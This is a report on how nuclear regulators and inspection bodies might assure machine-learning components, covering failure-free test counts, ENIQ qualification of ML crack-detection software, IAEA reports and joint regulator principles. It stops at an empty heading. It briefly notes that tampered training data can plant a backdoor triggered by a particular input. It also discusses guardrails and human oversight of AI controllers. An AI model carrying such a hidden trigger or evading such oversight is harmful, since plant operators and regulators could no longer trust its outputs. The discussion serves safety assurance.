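Some members are regulators, and others, such as TÜV Rheinland, give regulators technical support. France, Japan and Russia have no members. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has attended meetings since 2009 and reprints the document as a technical reference, but it is not a member and does not endorse the document for its own regulatory use.

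The task force began in 1994 under the European Commission. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hard guidelines made for computer software* reported that the task force's first common position appeared in September 2000, at the same time as the IAEA's first guide devoted to software. The task force has kept revising its text and updated seven chapters for the 2026 edition.

In this document, "shall" means that all members agree a licensee needs to meet the clause, and "should" means that most agree. Neither word creates a legal duty. The task force describes the document as an account of technical agreement, not a standard, a set of international regulations or a replacement for national policy. A licensee may propose an alternative to a "shall" clause, though members expect that the alternative "could be difficult to justify".

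The members settled several matters that regulators might otherwise have argued about on each project. The licensee and the regulator must agree at the start of a project on what evidence will demonstrate safety. The evidence must cover the finished product, the process that produced it and the competence of the people involved. Regulators should treat any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands with "extreme caution". A designer is not allowed to reach such a figure by combining four systems that each fail once in ten demands.

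The task force's only statement on AI is that its positions "remain applicable" to new technologies, including machine learning, so a learned component gets no exemption. No chapter explains how such a component could satisfy them, and some clauses are hard to apply to machine learning. Testers must compare calculated results with values worked out beforehand, which is possible only where someone can work out the right answer. Programs must use fixed-point arithmetic unless floating-point arithmetic demonstrably contributes to safety, but developers normally train networks in floating point and would have to convert them.

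### Good production and independent checks

British regulators ask for two kinds of evidence about a smart device, which they call production excellence and independent confidence-building measures. The task force, which ONR staff have chaired since 2007, adopted the same two requirements as a common position. To show production excellence, the licensee compares the maker's production process with a suitable safety standard and compensates for any gaps. For the confidence-building measures, it arranges checks independent of the maker, such as commissioning tests, statistical tests, analysis of the code or a study of the device's record in service.

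Compensating evidence has to address the particular gap. If a transmitter's maker has no record of testing how the software handles an out-of-range signal, the licensee might commission those tests. Even strong evidence of earthquake resistance would not fill that gap.

Makers can also change a product without telling anyone. The task force warns that a supplier might replace a conventional instrument with a smart one under the same catalogue entry, so purchasing staff must be able to notice the change. Each assessment applies only to one make, model, version, configuration and use. Smart devices can also contain a surprising amount of software. One smart sensor that the nuclear industry analysed had about 16,000 lines of code for measurement and another 100,000 for communications.

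A regulator can tolerate more secrecy from a device's maker when the plant needs less reliability from the device. If the device may fail more often than once in 100 demands, the licensee may not need the source code. At 1 in 100, the task force expects the licensee to obtain and analyse it. If the maker refuses, the licensee should document the refusal, show that no simpler or already justified device is available, and test the device statistically. Alternatively, the licensee can install several different instruments and claim less reliability for each. At 1 in 1,000, the task force wants full analysis of the code and circuits. These grades are recommended practices that most task force members support, though some may not apply them.

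The precedent for accepting unread software therefore extends only to about 1 in 100. It also depends on the assumption that reading the software would help. The task force tells licensees of safety systems to reverse-engineer a device if necessary, because this can recover rules that a programmer wrote. A network has no such rules, so tests have to provide more of the evidence.

### How many tests without a failure

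Suppose that a component fails with probability p each time the plant calls on it. If the demands are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs enough tests to make such a run unlikely for any component that is as bad as p:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number:

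n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Rounded up, the formula gives these counts:

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The task force says it takes about 50,000 tests to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that a device fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. If each test is a ten-minute simulated accident that must run in real time, even 30,000 tests would take one rig 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months. Twenty rigs could finish in under two weeks.

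The 95 per cent describes the test procedure, under which a component that fails with probability p or more has at most a one in twenty chance of passing. It is not the probability that this particular component's failure probability is below p. A Bayesian calculation does give that figure, but it needs a starting assumption about the failure probability. If all values from 0 to 1 are assumed equally likely, the required number of tests falls by one.

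This method is attractive for a learned component mainly because the tester does not need to know how the component works internally. However, the task force lists conditions for using the method, and a learned component can violate each of them.

The tests must be independent. A developer might produce 3,000 tests by making small variations on 30 simulator runs. A network that handles one run correctly will probably handle its near copies too, so the evidence may be little stronger than that from 30 tests, which support a claimed probability of failure of about 1 in 10.

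The tests must also match the demands that the plant will really make. Suppose that one demand in 100 comes from a rare kind of accident. A representative random series of 3,000 tests contains about 30 of these, and 30 successes show only that the component fails in fewer than about one in ten accidents of that kind. The overall figure of 1 in 1,000 still holds, but the evidence is weak for what may be the most dangerous case. If the simulator cannot reproduce the accident at all, the component could fail every time it happened, giving a true failure probability of at least 1 in 100, and still pass every test. Learned components are especially vulnerable to this, because an accident missing from the simulator is usually missing from the training data as well. Testers can reduce the problem by running a full series for each kind of accident, which requires several times as many tests.

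Somebody must recognise every wrong answer. That is hard for the fault-diagnosis network, whose only reference is the simulator's own label.

Test results remain valid only while the system and its surroundings stay the same. Drift breaks this condition, because tests run before a sensor was recalibrated provide little evidence about how the system will handle later readings. An engineer can calculate how a shifted reading affects a simple comparison of pressure with a limit, but generally has to retest a neural network. Alarms on unusual inputs help, but a combination of readings can be new to the network even when each reading is within its normal range.

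Retraining changes the component, so the test count restarts at zero. Repeated retraining also makes it more likely that some version will pass by luck. Suppose a developer retrains 20 times and runs a fresh series of 2,995 tests on each version. If every version's true failure rate is one in 1,000 demands, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A regulator who saw only the successful series would think the evidence much stronger than it was. The developer should therefore disclose every attempt, and someone else should hold the final tests.

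The task force gives years of service only limited credit as test evidence. The inputs, functions and version in that service must match those of the new use, and a protection system that has stood idle for ten years has had to respond to hardly any demands.

### Test pieces and the rule of 29

Inspectors who look for cracks in reactor components face the same statistical problem. They send ultrasound into a weld and look for echoes from flaws. Cracks in service are too rare to measure how often inspectors find them, so somebody has to make test pieces with deliberate flaws.

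In 1995, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) first published a method for qualifying non-destructive testing. Under the fifth issue, *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the plant operator first states which component needs inspection, which flaws the inspectors must find and how well they must perform. An independent qualification body then judges whether the equipment, the written procedure and the people can meet these requirements. This body may be an outside organisation, an independent part of the utility or a panel formed for a single case.

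The evidence consists of a technical justification and practical trials. The technical justification brings together physical reasoning, mathematical models, laboratory results and field experience. It also identifies the essential parameters, which are those that significantly affect the result, and how far each may vary. The practical trials apply the method to test pieces. They can be open, where the inspectors know where the flaws are and explain their results, or blind, where the inspectors do not know where the flaws are.

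If the method passes, the qualification body can issue a certificate that states any limitations, for example that the inspectors are qualified to detect flaws but not to measure them. The certificate for equipment and procedures stays valid until a technical change, which the body must assess. Certificates for people normally expire. Where national rules require qualification, the regulator still has to approve the inspection. *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) describes the outcome as generally a statement about whether there is high confidence in the inspection.

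Other inspection programmes set a numerical target, often 90 per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence. Here p, the chance of missing a flaw, is 0.1, and ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) is 28.4, so the inspector must find 29 flaws out of 29. A test with 28 flaws is too small because an inspector who detects exactly 90 per cent of flaws would find all 28 slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. If the inspector misses one flaw, the test needs 46, and the inspector must find the other 45.

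The rule applies only to flaws like those in the test. Finding 29 saw cuts does not show that an inspector can find tight fatigue cracks. The rule also does not count false calls, so software that marked the entire weld as suspicious would score 29 out of 29.

ENIQ observes that a purely statistical demonstration is not always practical because it would require too many test flaws. The technical justification is used to extend a few results to the remaining cases. For example, an engineer might argue that a larger crack in the same place and at the same angle reflects more sound, so an inspection system that detects the small crack will also detect the large one. This argument is weaker for a trained network, which might miss the large crack despite the stronger echo if its training data contained only small cracks.

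### ENIQ's practice for machine learning

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) adapts this method to learned software that reads inspection data. It distinguishes four uses: checking an analyst's completed work, alerting an analyst who still looks at everything, selecting the regions the analyst looks at, and performing the whole analysis. ENIQ concludes that the software needs qualification in all four, because even software that only checks an analyst's work can influence the analyst. Where the software selects the regions, qualification must focus on detection and position, since a person may never look at the rest.

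Developers must freeze the model before qualification. They need not justify each parameter, but they must describe the data in enough detail for others to judge whether it represents both flaws and harmless signals. They keep separate datasets for training, monitoring training and final evaluation. ENIQ expects the justification to rest more on experiments than on physical reasoning. It also recommends one blind trial instead of the usual pair of open and blind trials, and suggests that flaws under-represented in the training data may count as worst cases.

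The guidance excludes software that keeps learning, but ENIQ outlines how a plant might still benefit from new data. The qualified version does the inspection while a second version learns from the results. Nobody may use the second version's output until that version has been qualified too.

ENIQ also recommends monitoring the rate of false calls, which plants can count without knowing where the real cracks are. Inspection data contains far more harmless regions than flaws, so a model given unfamiliar data should first err by marking harmless regions as flaws. However, a small experiment in the United States produced the opposite result.

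Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, trained a network on ultrasonic images of a steel plate with four saw cuts. On images of one pipe section, which contained saw cuts and fatigue cracks, the network recognised 262 of 270 flaw images and raised no false alarms. On another pipe section, which contained three fatigue cracks, it missed all 128 flaw images but still scored 73 per cent for accuracy, because it raised no false alarms on the 352 images without flaws. This was a research model with very narrow training data, and nobody proposed to use it in a plant, but the result shows that a low false-alarm rate is not evidence of good detection.

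### Trials in the United States and Sweden

The most developed application is the inspection of the openings in a reactor vessel's lid. *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections*, an EPRI technical brief of October 2022, reports four tests of a model that marks suspicious regions for an analyst. The developers trained the model on data from retired vessels, new vessels and test pieces. The available data contained only cracks that ran along the tubes in these openings, so the developers added artificial signals for cracks that ran around the tubes.

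| Test by EPRI | Data | Share marked for review | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past inspections | A US plant where analysts had repeatedly missed or misjudged flaws | 13% | The model marked every flawed region |
| New vessel | 65 openings | Under 1% of the unflawed data | Few needless marks |
| Field trial | 78 openings at a working US plant | 2% | Same result as the plant's usual analysis |
| Mock qualification | More than five times the data of a normal procedure test | 13–59% | The model marked every flawed region |

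The field trial ran alongside the official inspection, and the two teams communicated only through the utility's staff. EPRI's analysts first tried the model on data from the previous outage, and it marked 5 per cent of the data. It kept reacting to a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes, so the analysts retrained it on site with three data files and checked it against benchmark data. On the new inspection, the model cut the data for review from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. EPRI Journal reports that analysis took about four minutes per opening, whereas the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has estimated about 90 minutes for a full review.

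Agreement with the usual analysis is useful evidence of time saved, but weaker evidence of detection, since both teams could have missed the same crack and nobody cut up the vessel lid to check. Retraining on three local files removed more than half of the needless marks, but in a qualified inspection the same change would have invalidated the certificate until the qualification body had assessed it. EPRI recognises this conflict and proposes freezing the model before the test begins.

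In June 2025 the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first to use machine learning to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. The Finnish company Trueflaw developed the system with EPRI, and the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification. Swedish rules require operators to inspect reactor pressure vessels with qualified systems, as Vattenfall's *PBM 2* sets out. Ringhals had no suitable test pieces, so EPRI shipped American ones, which the Centre reviewed and approved. The two countries could therefore share test pieces without Sweden having to accept an American decision.

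The model had to mark every flaw in the blind test before any analyst could start. EPRI Journal reports that the model did, and that every analyst who then took the test passed. Neither account gives the number of flaws. A perfect score on 10 flaws would support a detection rate of at least 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, while a perfect score on 100 would support at least 97 per cent.

At the first of two outages, the analysts distrusted the model and reviewed all the data themselves. Within days they were satisfied that it missed nothing, and at the second outage they relied on it from the start. Because real cracks are so rare, a few days of agreement mostly confirm that the model does not flag sound metal, and the blind test is much better evidence of how well it detects cracks.

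PNNL's results for another component were less favourable. With NRC funding, Elen and colleagues tested a commercial Trueflaw model on welds between different metals, in test pieces that mostly contained fatigue cracks. A senior ultrasonic inspector compared each of the model's marks with the known flaws. The April 2025 version had a detection rate of 92.5 per cent, with three misses, which implies about 40 chances to detect a flaw. The 95 per cent bounds on that rate were 81 and 99 per cent, so the trial did not demonstrate 90 per cent detection. Fewer than half of the model's calls that the team counted were real flaws.

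A newer version found every flaw but made more false calls. Elen reports the same trade-off between the two versions in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. A few months of development had changed both the detection rate and the analysts' workload, so a certificate for the April version would have been little evidence of how its successor performed. The Ringhals qualification does not extend to these welds, even though the same company supplied both models.

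### What carries over to plant control

Several practices from inspection transfer fairly easily to a learned component in plant control, such as one that adjusts the flow of water to a steam generator. The operator can state the task and its limits in advance, the developer can freeze the model and document its training data, and an independent body can keep a set of secret tests. A certificate can name the exact version and the plant conditions it covers. The smart-device clauses add an analysis of failure modes and of faults shared between copies, which an assessor can study from the outside.

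The tests themselves transfer less well to controllers. Inspection software does not affect the ultrasonic signal from a crack, so a qualification body can test any number of models on the same recording. A controller's output, however, changes its next input. If it opens a valve slightly further than the controller in use when the recording was made, the water level takes a path that no recording contains. The assessor therefore needs a simulator that responds to the controller, and the evidence can be no better than that simulator. An assessor can make a cracked piece of steel and measure the crack, but cannot stage most reactor accidents in a real plant.

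The time available to correct a mistake also matters. Analysts at Ringhals worked on a reactor that was shut down and could go back to the complete data whenever they doubted the model. A controller's mistake, however, may need correction within seconds, so ordinary code or separate equipment has to limit what the controller can do.

A controller works continuously, so its reliability is measured as a rate of failure over time. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt), so 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r requires about 3/r years without one. To show that dangerous failures occur less than once in 100 years on average, the developer needs about 300 years of representative operation without one. Thirty plants could accumulate that in ten years, provided that nobody retrained the model and conditions at all the plants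 were alike. Simulation is faster, but the regulator would have to trust the simulator.

The task force recommends keeping reliability claims for complex control systems low and getting the necessary risk reduction from simple protection systems. A learned controller could fit that arrangement if its claim were no stronger than 1 in 100, the limit for smart devices whose code has not been read, and if a conventional shutdown system did not depend on it. The precedents give little support for putting the learned component in the shutdown system. The task force wants code analysis as well as tests for a claim of 1 in 1,000, and nobody yet knows how to do an analysis that would serve the same purpose for most neural networks.

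## What the IAEA has published and convened on AI

Regulators' experience with software they cannot fully inspect is scattered across documents from different bodies. The IAEA is an obvious place to bring it together because almost every country with nuclear power is a member. Since 2021 the IAEA has pursued two lines of work on AI in nuclear plants, one on deployment and one on safety implications. The deployment work led to a 70-page report in September 2025. By early December 2026, the work on safety implications had led to several meetings but apparently no publication.

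### From a broad survey to a promised safety document

In 2021 the IAEA held a technical meeting on AI that covered nearly all its fields of work, from fusion and power plants to security. It then published an overview book, *Artificial Intelligence for Accelerating Nuclear Applications, Science and Technology* (2022). Brown (2022) of the US Brookhaven National Laboratory filed the manuscript, in which one of the ten subject chapters covers nuclear power. The summary describes the current task in nuclear power as moving AI from pilot studies to wider use.

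In July 2022 a smaller group of experts gave the IAEA six recommendations. The IAEA listed them when it announced a later event, the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence Solutions*:

- publish general guidance on developing and deploying AI
- set up a collaborating centre on AI
- publish a user's guide to AI methods and metrics
- help regulators align their national frameworks, and publish the resulting consensus
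- publish an account of successful uses
- run benchmark exercises, in which different developers' models compete on the same task

The IAEA started with the general guidance, which became the 2025 report, although aligning national frameworks would have contributed most to a common approach to assurance.

The IAEA's project on safety began with its *Technical Meeting on the Safety Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, held in Vienna in October 2023. In the meeting announcement, the IAEA acknowledged that traditional software verification and validation alone cannot establish how reliable an AI application is, because the algorithms are complex and use large amounts of data. It also said it is challenging to demonstrate that a failed AI application would not interfere with safety functions.

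The concession is reasonable for a fault-diagnosis network, but it is too broad for a small network whose output can be checked by proof against a known formula. The word "alone" also matters because a supplier still has to do the ordinary checks on the code that reads the sensors and displays the result. The IAEA did not say what additional evidence would be enough.

The IAEA planned to publish the project's outcomes in a TECDOC, one of a series of technical documents that do not have the status of safety standards. The results were meant to help states prepare their own frameworks for evaluating AI. In its September 2025 report, the IAEA left the safety and security aspects of AI to "a dedicated IAEA publication", but did not say whether it meant the TECDOC. Neither document seems to have come out by early December 2026, more than three years after the Vienna meeting. Without them, national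 regulators had no IAEA text on assuring AI, because the deployment report deliberately leaves that subject out.

### Who wrote the deployment report

The IAEA's Division of Nuclear Power was responsible for the report, NR-T-1.26. Participants discussed a draft at the US regulator's headquarters in March 2024, and the IAEA published the final text 18 months later.

The report warns that it does not rest on a consensus of all member states. The warning matters because 43 of the 59 listed contributors and reviewers worked in the United States (24), Canada (10) or China (9). None worked in Russia, Japan or India, which all have large nuclear programmes, though other states could comment before publication. Only eight worked for nuclear regulators, five at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and three at its Canadian counterpart. Most of the people who wrote the advice would be applying for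 approval or supporting applicants.

Despite its stated scope, the report contains a good deal about safety, including sections on risk assessment, human factors and dealing with regulators. These sections are useful as a list of things to consider, but they do not specify how much evidence a regulator should require.

### Advice on the life cycle

The IAEA recommends that developers first ask why they need AI and whether another technology would work. They then have to turn the plant's need into a task that a model can learn. The report calls the match between the need and the task "goal alignment" and warns that a mismatch can lead to unsafe decisions.

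Its example of a camera that looks for fires shows how this works. A missed fire is much worse than a false alarm, so the developer can set the system to raise the alarm even when a fire is unlikely. Let p be the probability of a fire according to the model, M the cost of a missed fire and F the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The alarm is the better choice when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

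p > F / (F + M)

The system should raise the alarm when the probability of fire is above 1 per cent if a missed fire is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, or above 10 per cent if it is 9 times as bad. The IAEA recommends this kind of bias but suggests no ratio, so two regulators could both follow the advice and expect thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

According to the report, developers usually test a model on data that resembles its training data, so the results may not hold for rare events missing from both sets. The experts write that traditional verification and validation "may or may not be robust enough" for AI, and that researchers are still working on alternatives. They also consider a score of 100 per cent a likely sign of a poor test set. That is a reasonable warning about overall accuracy, but some crack detectors have legitimately found every flaw in a test.

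The report recommends testing the whole system, including the people who will use it, in a realistic setting. Like SSG-39, it suggests running the new system alongside the old one for a time.

An AI model's performance can decline after installation for ordinary reasons. In one of the report's examples, a model sorts staff reports of equipment problems by severity, but may begin to misclassify them as older employees leave and newer ones write in a different style. The IAEA therefore recommends testing models periodically and retraining them if their performance becomes unacceptable.

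The IAEA's experts think retraining should not affect a tool's licensing basis (the information supporting the regulator's approval) unless the tool's functions or its effect on safety change significantly. This is looser than ENIQ's existing practice for nuclear inspection software, under which every retrained version needs its own assessment. The stricter rule is safer wherever a plant relies on the model, because retraining can change any of a network's answers even if its official function stays the same.

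### Which data can support which claim

A developer normally divides the data into three sets, using training data to adjust the model's parameters, validation data to choose settings such as the model's size, and test data to evaluate the finished model. "Validation" here is a step in development, not validation in the nuclear sense, so a regulator may take good validation results as much stronger evidence than they are.

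The IAEA ranks sources of data by how well they suit each purpose:

| Source | Training and tuning | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Field data from working plants | Suitable | Preferred |
| Laboratory data | Suitable | Best substitute for field data, if the developer explains why it is relevant |
| Artificial data, such as simulations or altered recordings | Suitable | Usually not ideal; needs a stronger justification |
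| Unvetted data, such as public data sets | Needs justification | Needs justification; may overlap with the training data |

This part of the report is probably the most useful to a regulator, because it separates data good enough to train a model from data good enough to prove that the model works. For example, developers of inspection software have added artificial crack signals to their training data when they lacked real examples. That is sensible, but testing the model on artificial signals of the same kind might show only that it recognises traces of the method used to make them. The IAEA asks developers to rule this out.

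Almost no field data exists for serious accidents, so a component meant to respond to them must rely mainly on simulations. Under the report's ranking, simulations need the strongest justification when used for testing. The report does not specify how strong that justification must be. It lists questions about the quantity, relevance, distribution and possible bias of the data, but places the metrics for answering them outside its scope.

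### Human oversight and the route to autonomy

The report distinguishes three modes of human oversight. With a human in the loop, the AI system recommends and a person decides. With a human on the loop, the system decides while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts with little or no human involvement. The report refers to the US regulator's scale of autonomy levels for finer distinctions.

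They also describe moving an AI system from advice to autonomy in stages. The system first makes recommendations while the plant operates in the traditional way. If it performs well, it takes on more tasks under supervision, and it may eventually run without supervision. The IAEA recommends that the operator document this plan and specify in advance how to measure performance at each stage.

A plant deciding whether to remove the operators should count all wrong recommendations, including those that operators corrected. Suppose one recommendation in 200 is wrong and operators catch nine out of ten of these errors. Then one recommendation in 2,000 leads to a wrong action. If the plant removes the operators because of that record, wrong actions will happen ten times as often.

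Even that count can mislead if operators stop checking. The IAEA's experts point out that a person who accepts every recommendation is not a backstop. They also list well-known problems with automation, such as too much trust and the loss of skills through lack of practice. A more reliable advisory system can make these problems worse, since operators have fewer errors to notice. A plant could measure the effect by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator exercises and recording how many the crew rejects.

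The staged route works best for frequent, routine decisions, where errors show up quickly. Years of good advice on routine operation provide little evidence of how the system would perform in an accident that never occurred in that time, so it could be given autonomy based on its record in one set of conditions and then operate in another.

### Guardrails

In the report, guardrails are physical or digital constraints on what an AI system can do. Ordinary code might block any command outside a safe range, an operator might be able to override the system, or a monitor might raise an alert when the system approaches a boundary. Guardrails are attractive for assurance because engineers can specify and verify simple ones by conventional methods, even if they cannot do so for the neural network they constrain.

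A guardrail that limits only how fast a controller acts can still allow an unsafe result. Suppose a rule lets a learned controller move a valve by no more than 1 per cent of its range per minute. The controller could still close a fully open valve in 100 minutes. The plant would also need a limit on the result, such as a minimum water level at which a conventional system takes over.

The IAEA also suggests that an AI system could detect its own declining performance and switch to a safe mode. A separate monitor would provide stronger evidence of a decline, because a network that estimates the plant's state incorrectly may also be wrong about its own performance.

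The report is inconsistent about whether AI belongs in safety critical systems. It recommends isolating AI from such systems, including reactor control, but also discusses limits for an AI system that controls a reactor and a backup for an AI system that performs emergency shutdown. These examples are hypothetical, but a supplier could cite them to support a shutdown system that uses machine learning, and a regulator could cite the recommendation to oppose it. A Safety Guide would need to resolve this inconsistency.

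### Does accuracy cost explainability?

The IAEA says that models generally become less explainable as they become more accurate. It contrasts deep neural networks, which it calls highly accurate but hard to interpret, with decision trees and linear regression, which people can follow. It cites no study for this trade-off, which machine learning research only partly supports.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. Rudin argued that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. Caruana and colleagues had found an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model predicted which pneumonia patients would die by adding up a readable curve for each patient characteristic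 and for some pairs of characteristics. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods. Reading the model also revealed a problem that an accuracy score on similar data would have missed. The model had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk, because asthmatic patients in the data did better after hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered these patients.

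Complex models can be less accurate than simple ones when data is scarce, and the IAEA's report notes that nuclear data sets tend to be small. Suppose a bearing's temperature rises by one degree a month, but three imperfect readings show total increases of 0, 1.3 and 1.9 degrees at months 0, 1 and 2. A curve with three adjustable numbers passes through all three readings but predicts 1.8 degrees for month 3. The best straight line misses every reading slightly but predicts 2.97 degrees, close to the true value of 3.

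The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is more plausible for ultrasonic images and text, where a single pixel or letter means little on its own and deep networks have clearly outperformed simple models. For pressures, temperatures and flows, a regulator should not accept that the trade-off exists without evidence. The developer can provide this evidence by training an interpretable model on the same data and reporting how much accuracy the opaque model adds.

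### Meetings in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA held its next meeting on safety, the *Technical Meeting on Safety Considerations in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in Daejeon, South Korea, in November 2025. The meeting dealt with human factors and with instrumentation and control, and the IAEA wanted material from it for future revisions of Safety Guides SSG-39 and SSG-51. In the announcement, the IAEA acknowledged that the industry's reliance on proven technology had made it hard to keep safety guidelines up to date with digital technology, particularly guidelines that need the consensus of all member states, and that AI was moving even faster. At the 2023 meeting, several states had asked for discussions on safety guidelines.

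A larger event followed in December. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *IAEA hosts landmark symposium* (2025), people from more than 250 organisations came to Vienna for the IAEA's *International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy*. The main subjects were nuclear power for data centres and the use of AI to make the nuclear industry more efficient. The IAEA promised on its flyer that the outcomes would contribute to "a framework for responsible and effective integration of AI". "Framework" here seems to mean broad cooperation between the AI and nuclear industries, which need not include any test that a learned component must pass.

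In September 2026 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency held a joint workshop on the use of AI in fuel cycle facilities, which include the plants that make nuclear fuel and reprocess it after use. According to SNETP's *IAEA-NEA Joint Workshop on Safety Considerations in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the programme covered robotics as well as AI, and included the application of IAEA safety standards, the qualification and testing of new technologies, and regulatory review. Some hazards at these facilities differ from those at a power plant, so assurance criteria written only for reactor control would miss them. For instance, a robot that handles nuclear material must not bring together enough of it to start a chain reaction.

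The year's work ended with a hybrid meeting in Vienna from 30 November to 4 December. At the meeting, the IAEA described its AI working group as a collaboration of 30 member states and more than 130 experts. The group belongs to the IAEA's network on innovation for operating plants, which also produced the 2025 report.

The IAEA has also started a research project on the computer security of AI in nuclear technology. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* reports that participants will develop ways to find and protect against vulnerabilities, security assessment tools that use AI, and training for staff. Research organisations in all member states could submit proposals until 30 November 2025. Computer security matters for safety because an attacker who tampers with training data can plant a fault that appears only when the model receives a particular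 input, so even thousands of representative tests could miss it.

### What shared knowledge can achieve without agreed criteria

The IAEA's experts suggest that the nuclear industry may have been slow to adopt AI because its members share too little knowledge. Sharing more makes sense because operators have the data but often lack the skills to build models, while universities and software companies have the skills but often lack the data. Important failures are also rare at any one plant.

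Pooling records from several plants can allow a test to support a stronger claim. If a plant has records of only three bearing failures and a monitor detects all of them, the result supports a detection rate of at least 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If 30 similar plants contribute three failures each and the monitor detects all 90, that minimum rises to about 97 per cent. The calculation assumes that the pumps and sensors are comparable, which the plants would have to establish first. Owners may also refuse to share commercially sensitive records. The IAEA recommends removing identifying details, and collecting data from closed plants while it is still accessible.

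Exchange also helps regulators who have few AI specialists of their own, and it can prevent premature rules. A detailed standard written for the neural networks of 2021 might have suited later language models poorly. Such material ages quickly. The 2025 report, citing a paper from 2020, states that even systems with hundreds of billions of parameters show no signs of common sense, an assessment that was already out of date when the report appeared.

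But sharing knowledge does not establish what evidence will be enough. A supplier could follow all the advice in the report and still not know how many missed failures a regulator will tolerate, or whether test data can come from a simulator. The inspection model at Ringhals, the most advanced safety-related use so far, suggests that this uncertainty matters, because its developers had a defined route to approval that included a blind test set by an independent body. Inspection is an easier case than control, so this one success does not prove that clear criteria would speed up adoption elsewhere. But a lack of clear criteria explains the pattern at least as well as the IAEA's explanation does.

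The report also depends on what operators and suppliers choose to share, and they have more reason to present a successful pilot than an abandoned one. Its section on business value is mostly a list of benefits. The China Nuclear Power Engineering Company is more candid in an annex. It reports that some of its AI applications are in use at commercial plants, but that validating some applications "is still unachievable" before delivery to the utility. Regulators would learn a lot from knowing which applications those were and why they could not be validated.

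The benchmark exercises that the experts proposed in 2022 could help regulators move from sharing knowledge to agreeing on criteria. Regulators in several countries could examine the same model's results on the same data. They would then know that any remaining disagreement about the pass mark came from different views of acceptable risk, not different tests. The IAEA warns, however, that developers may train their models on a benchmark once it is public, so an independent body would have to keep part of the data secret, as qualification bodies already do with their blind test pieces.

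## The joint principles of the Canadian, British and American regulators

While the IAEA was still preparing its document on the safety implications of AI, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper covers existing engineering principles, human factors, system architecture, life-cycle management and documentation.

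The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities* says the three regulators began working together informally in March 2022. According to Churchill's *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they set up a working group that November. The paper took about another 22 months, although only three English-speaking regulators had to agree and nothing in it was binding. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) describes the paper as the first set of AI principles for the nuclear sector that regulators from different countries had produced together.

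In their disclaimer, the three regulators write that the document "should not be considered to represent either requirements or guidance". Any future rules would go through each agency's usual process. They also warn that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still assess a similar use themselves and reject it. They promise to harmonise their approaches as far as practicable. The result is a modest form of common framework, in which the regulators share principles but not acceptance criteria.

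### A grid of consequence and autonomy

The regulators sort uses of AI by how badly a failure could affect safety or security, and by how much the system does without a person. This gives four regions:

| | A person can check the output before anyone acts on it | The system acts with little or no checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: verify every output robustly | Region 4: the AI must work properly, or a more robust system must limit the effects of its failure |
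| **Failure has little or no effect** | Region 1: more freedom to deploy | Region 2: keep the model up to date and control changes to it |

Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in the time available for checking. An AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system belongs in region 3, because they can check its output before the system is built. An error they miss could still end up in several reactors and lead to a common cause failure. Software that optimises reactor control or protection belongs in region 4, because even if a person could check its output, the plant would already have acted on it.

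The grid indicates how much assurance a use needs, but not how much a developer can provide. The small network that estimates the margin to overheating inside a protection system would be in region 4, while the larger one that suggests fault names to control room staff would be in region 3. A developer can check the small network against a formula for every input, but cannot write a complete specification for the larger one. A regulator who relied on the grid alone would therefore be more suspicious of the small network, although it is easier to assure.

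Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the British regulator, ONR, also considers whether anyone would notice a failure. If an AI system has a minor effect on safety functions, Adelard rates the risk as low when failures are detectable and medium when they are not. If the effect is significant, the ratings are medium and high respectively. Detectability matters most in region 3, which depends on people checking the output. An operator can reject a diagnosis that contradicts every gauge, but may accept a plausible wrong one until the error starts to affect other equipment.

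### Advice on design, people and maintenance

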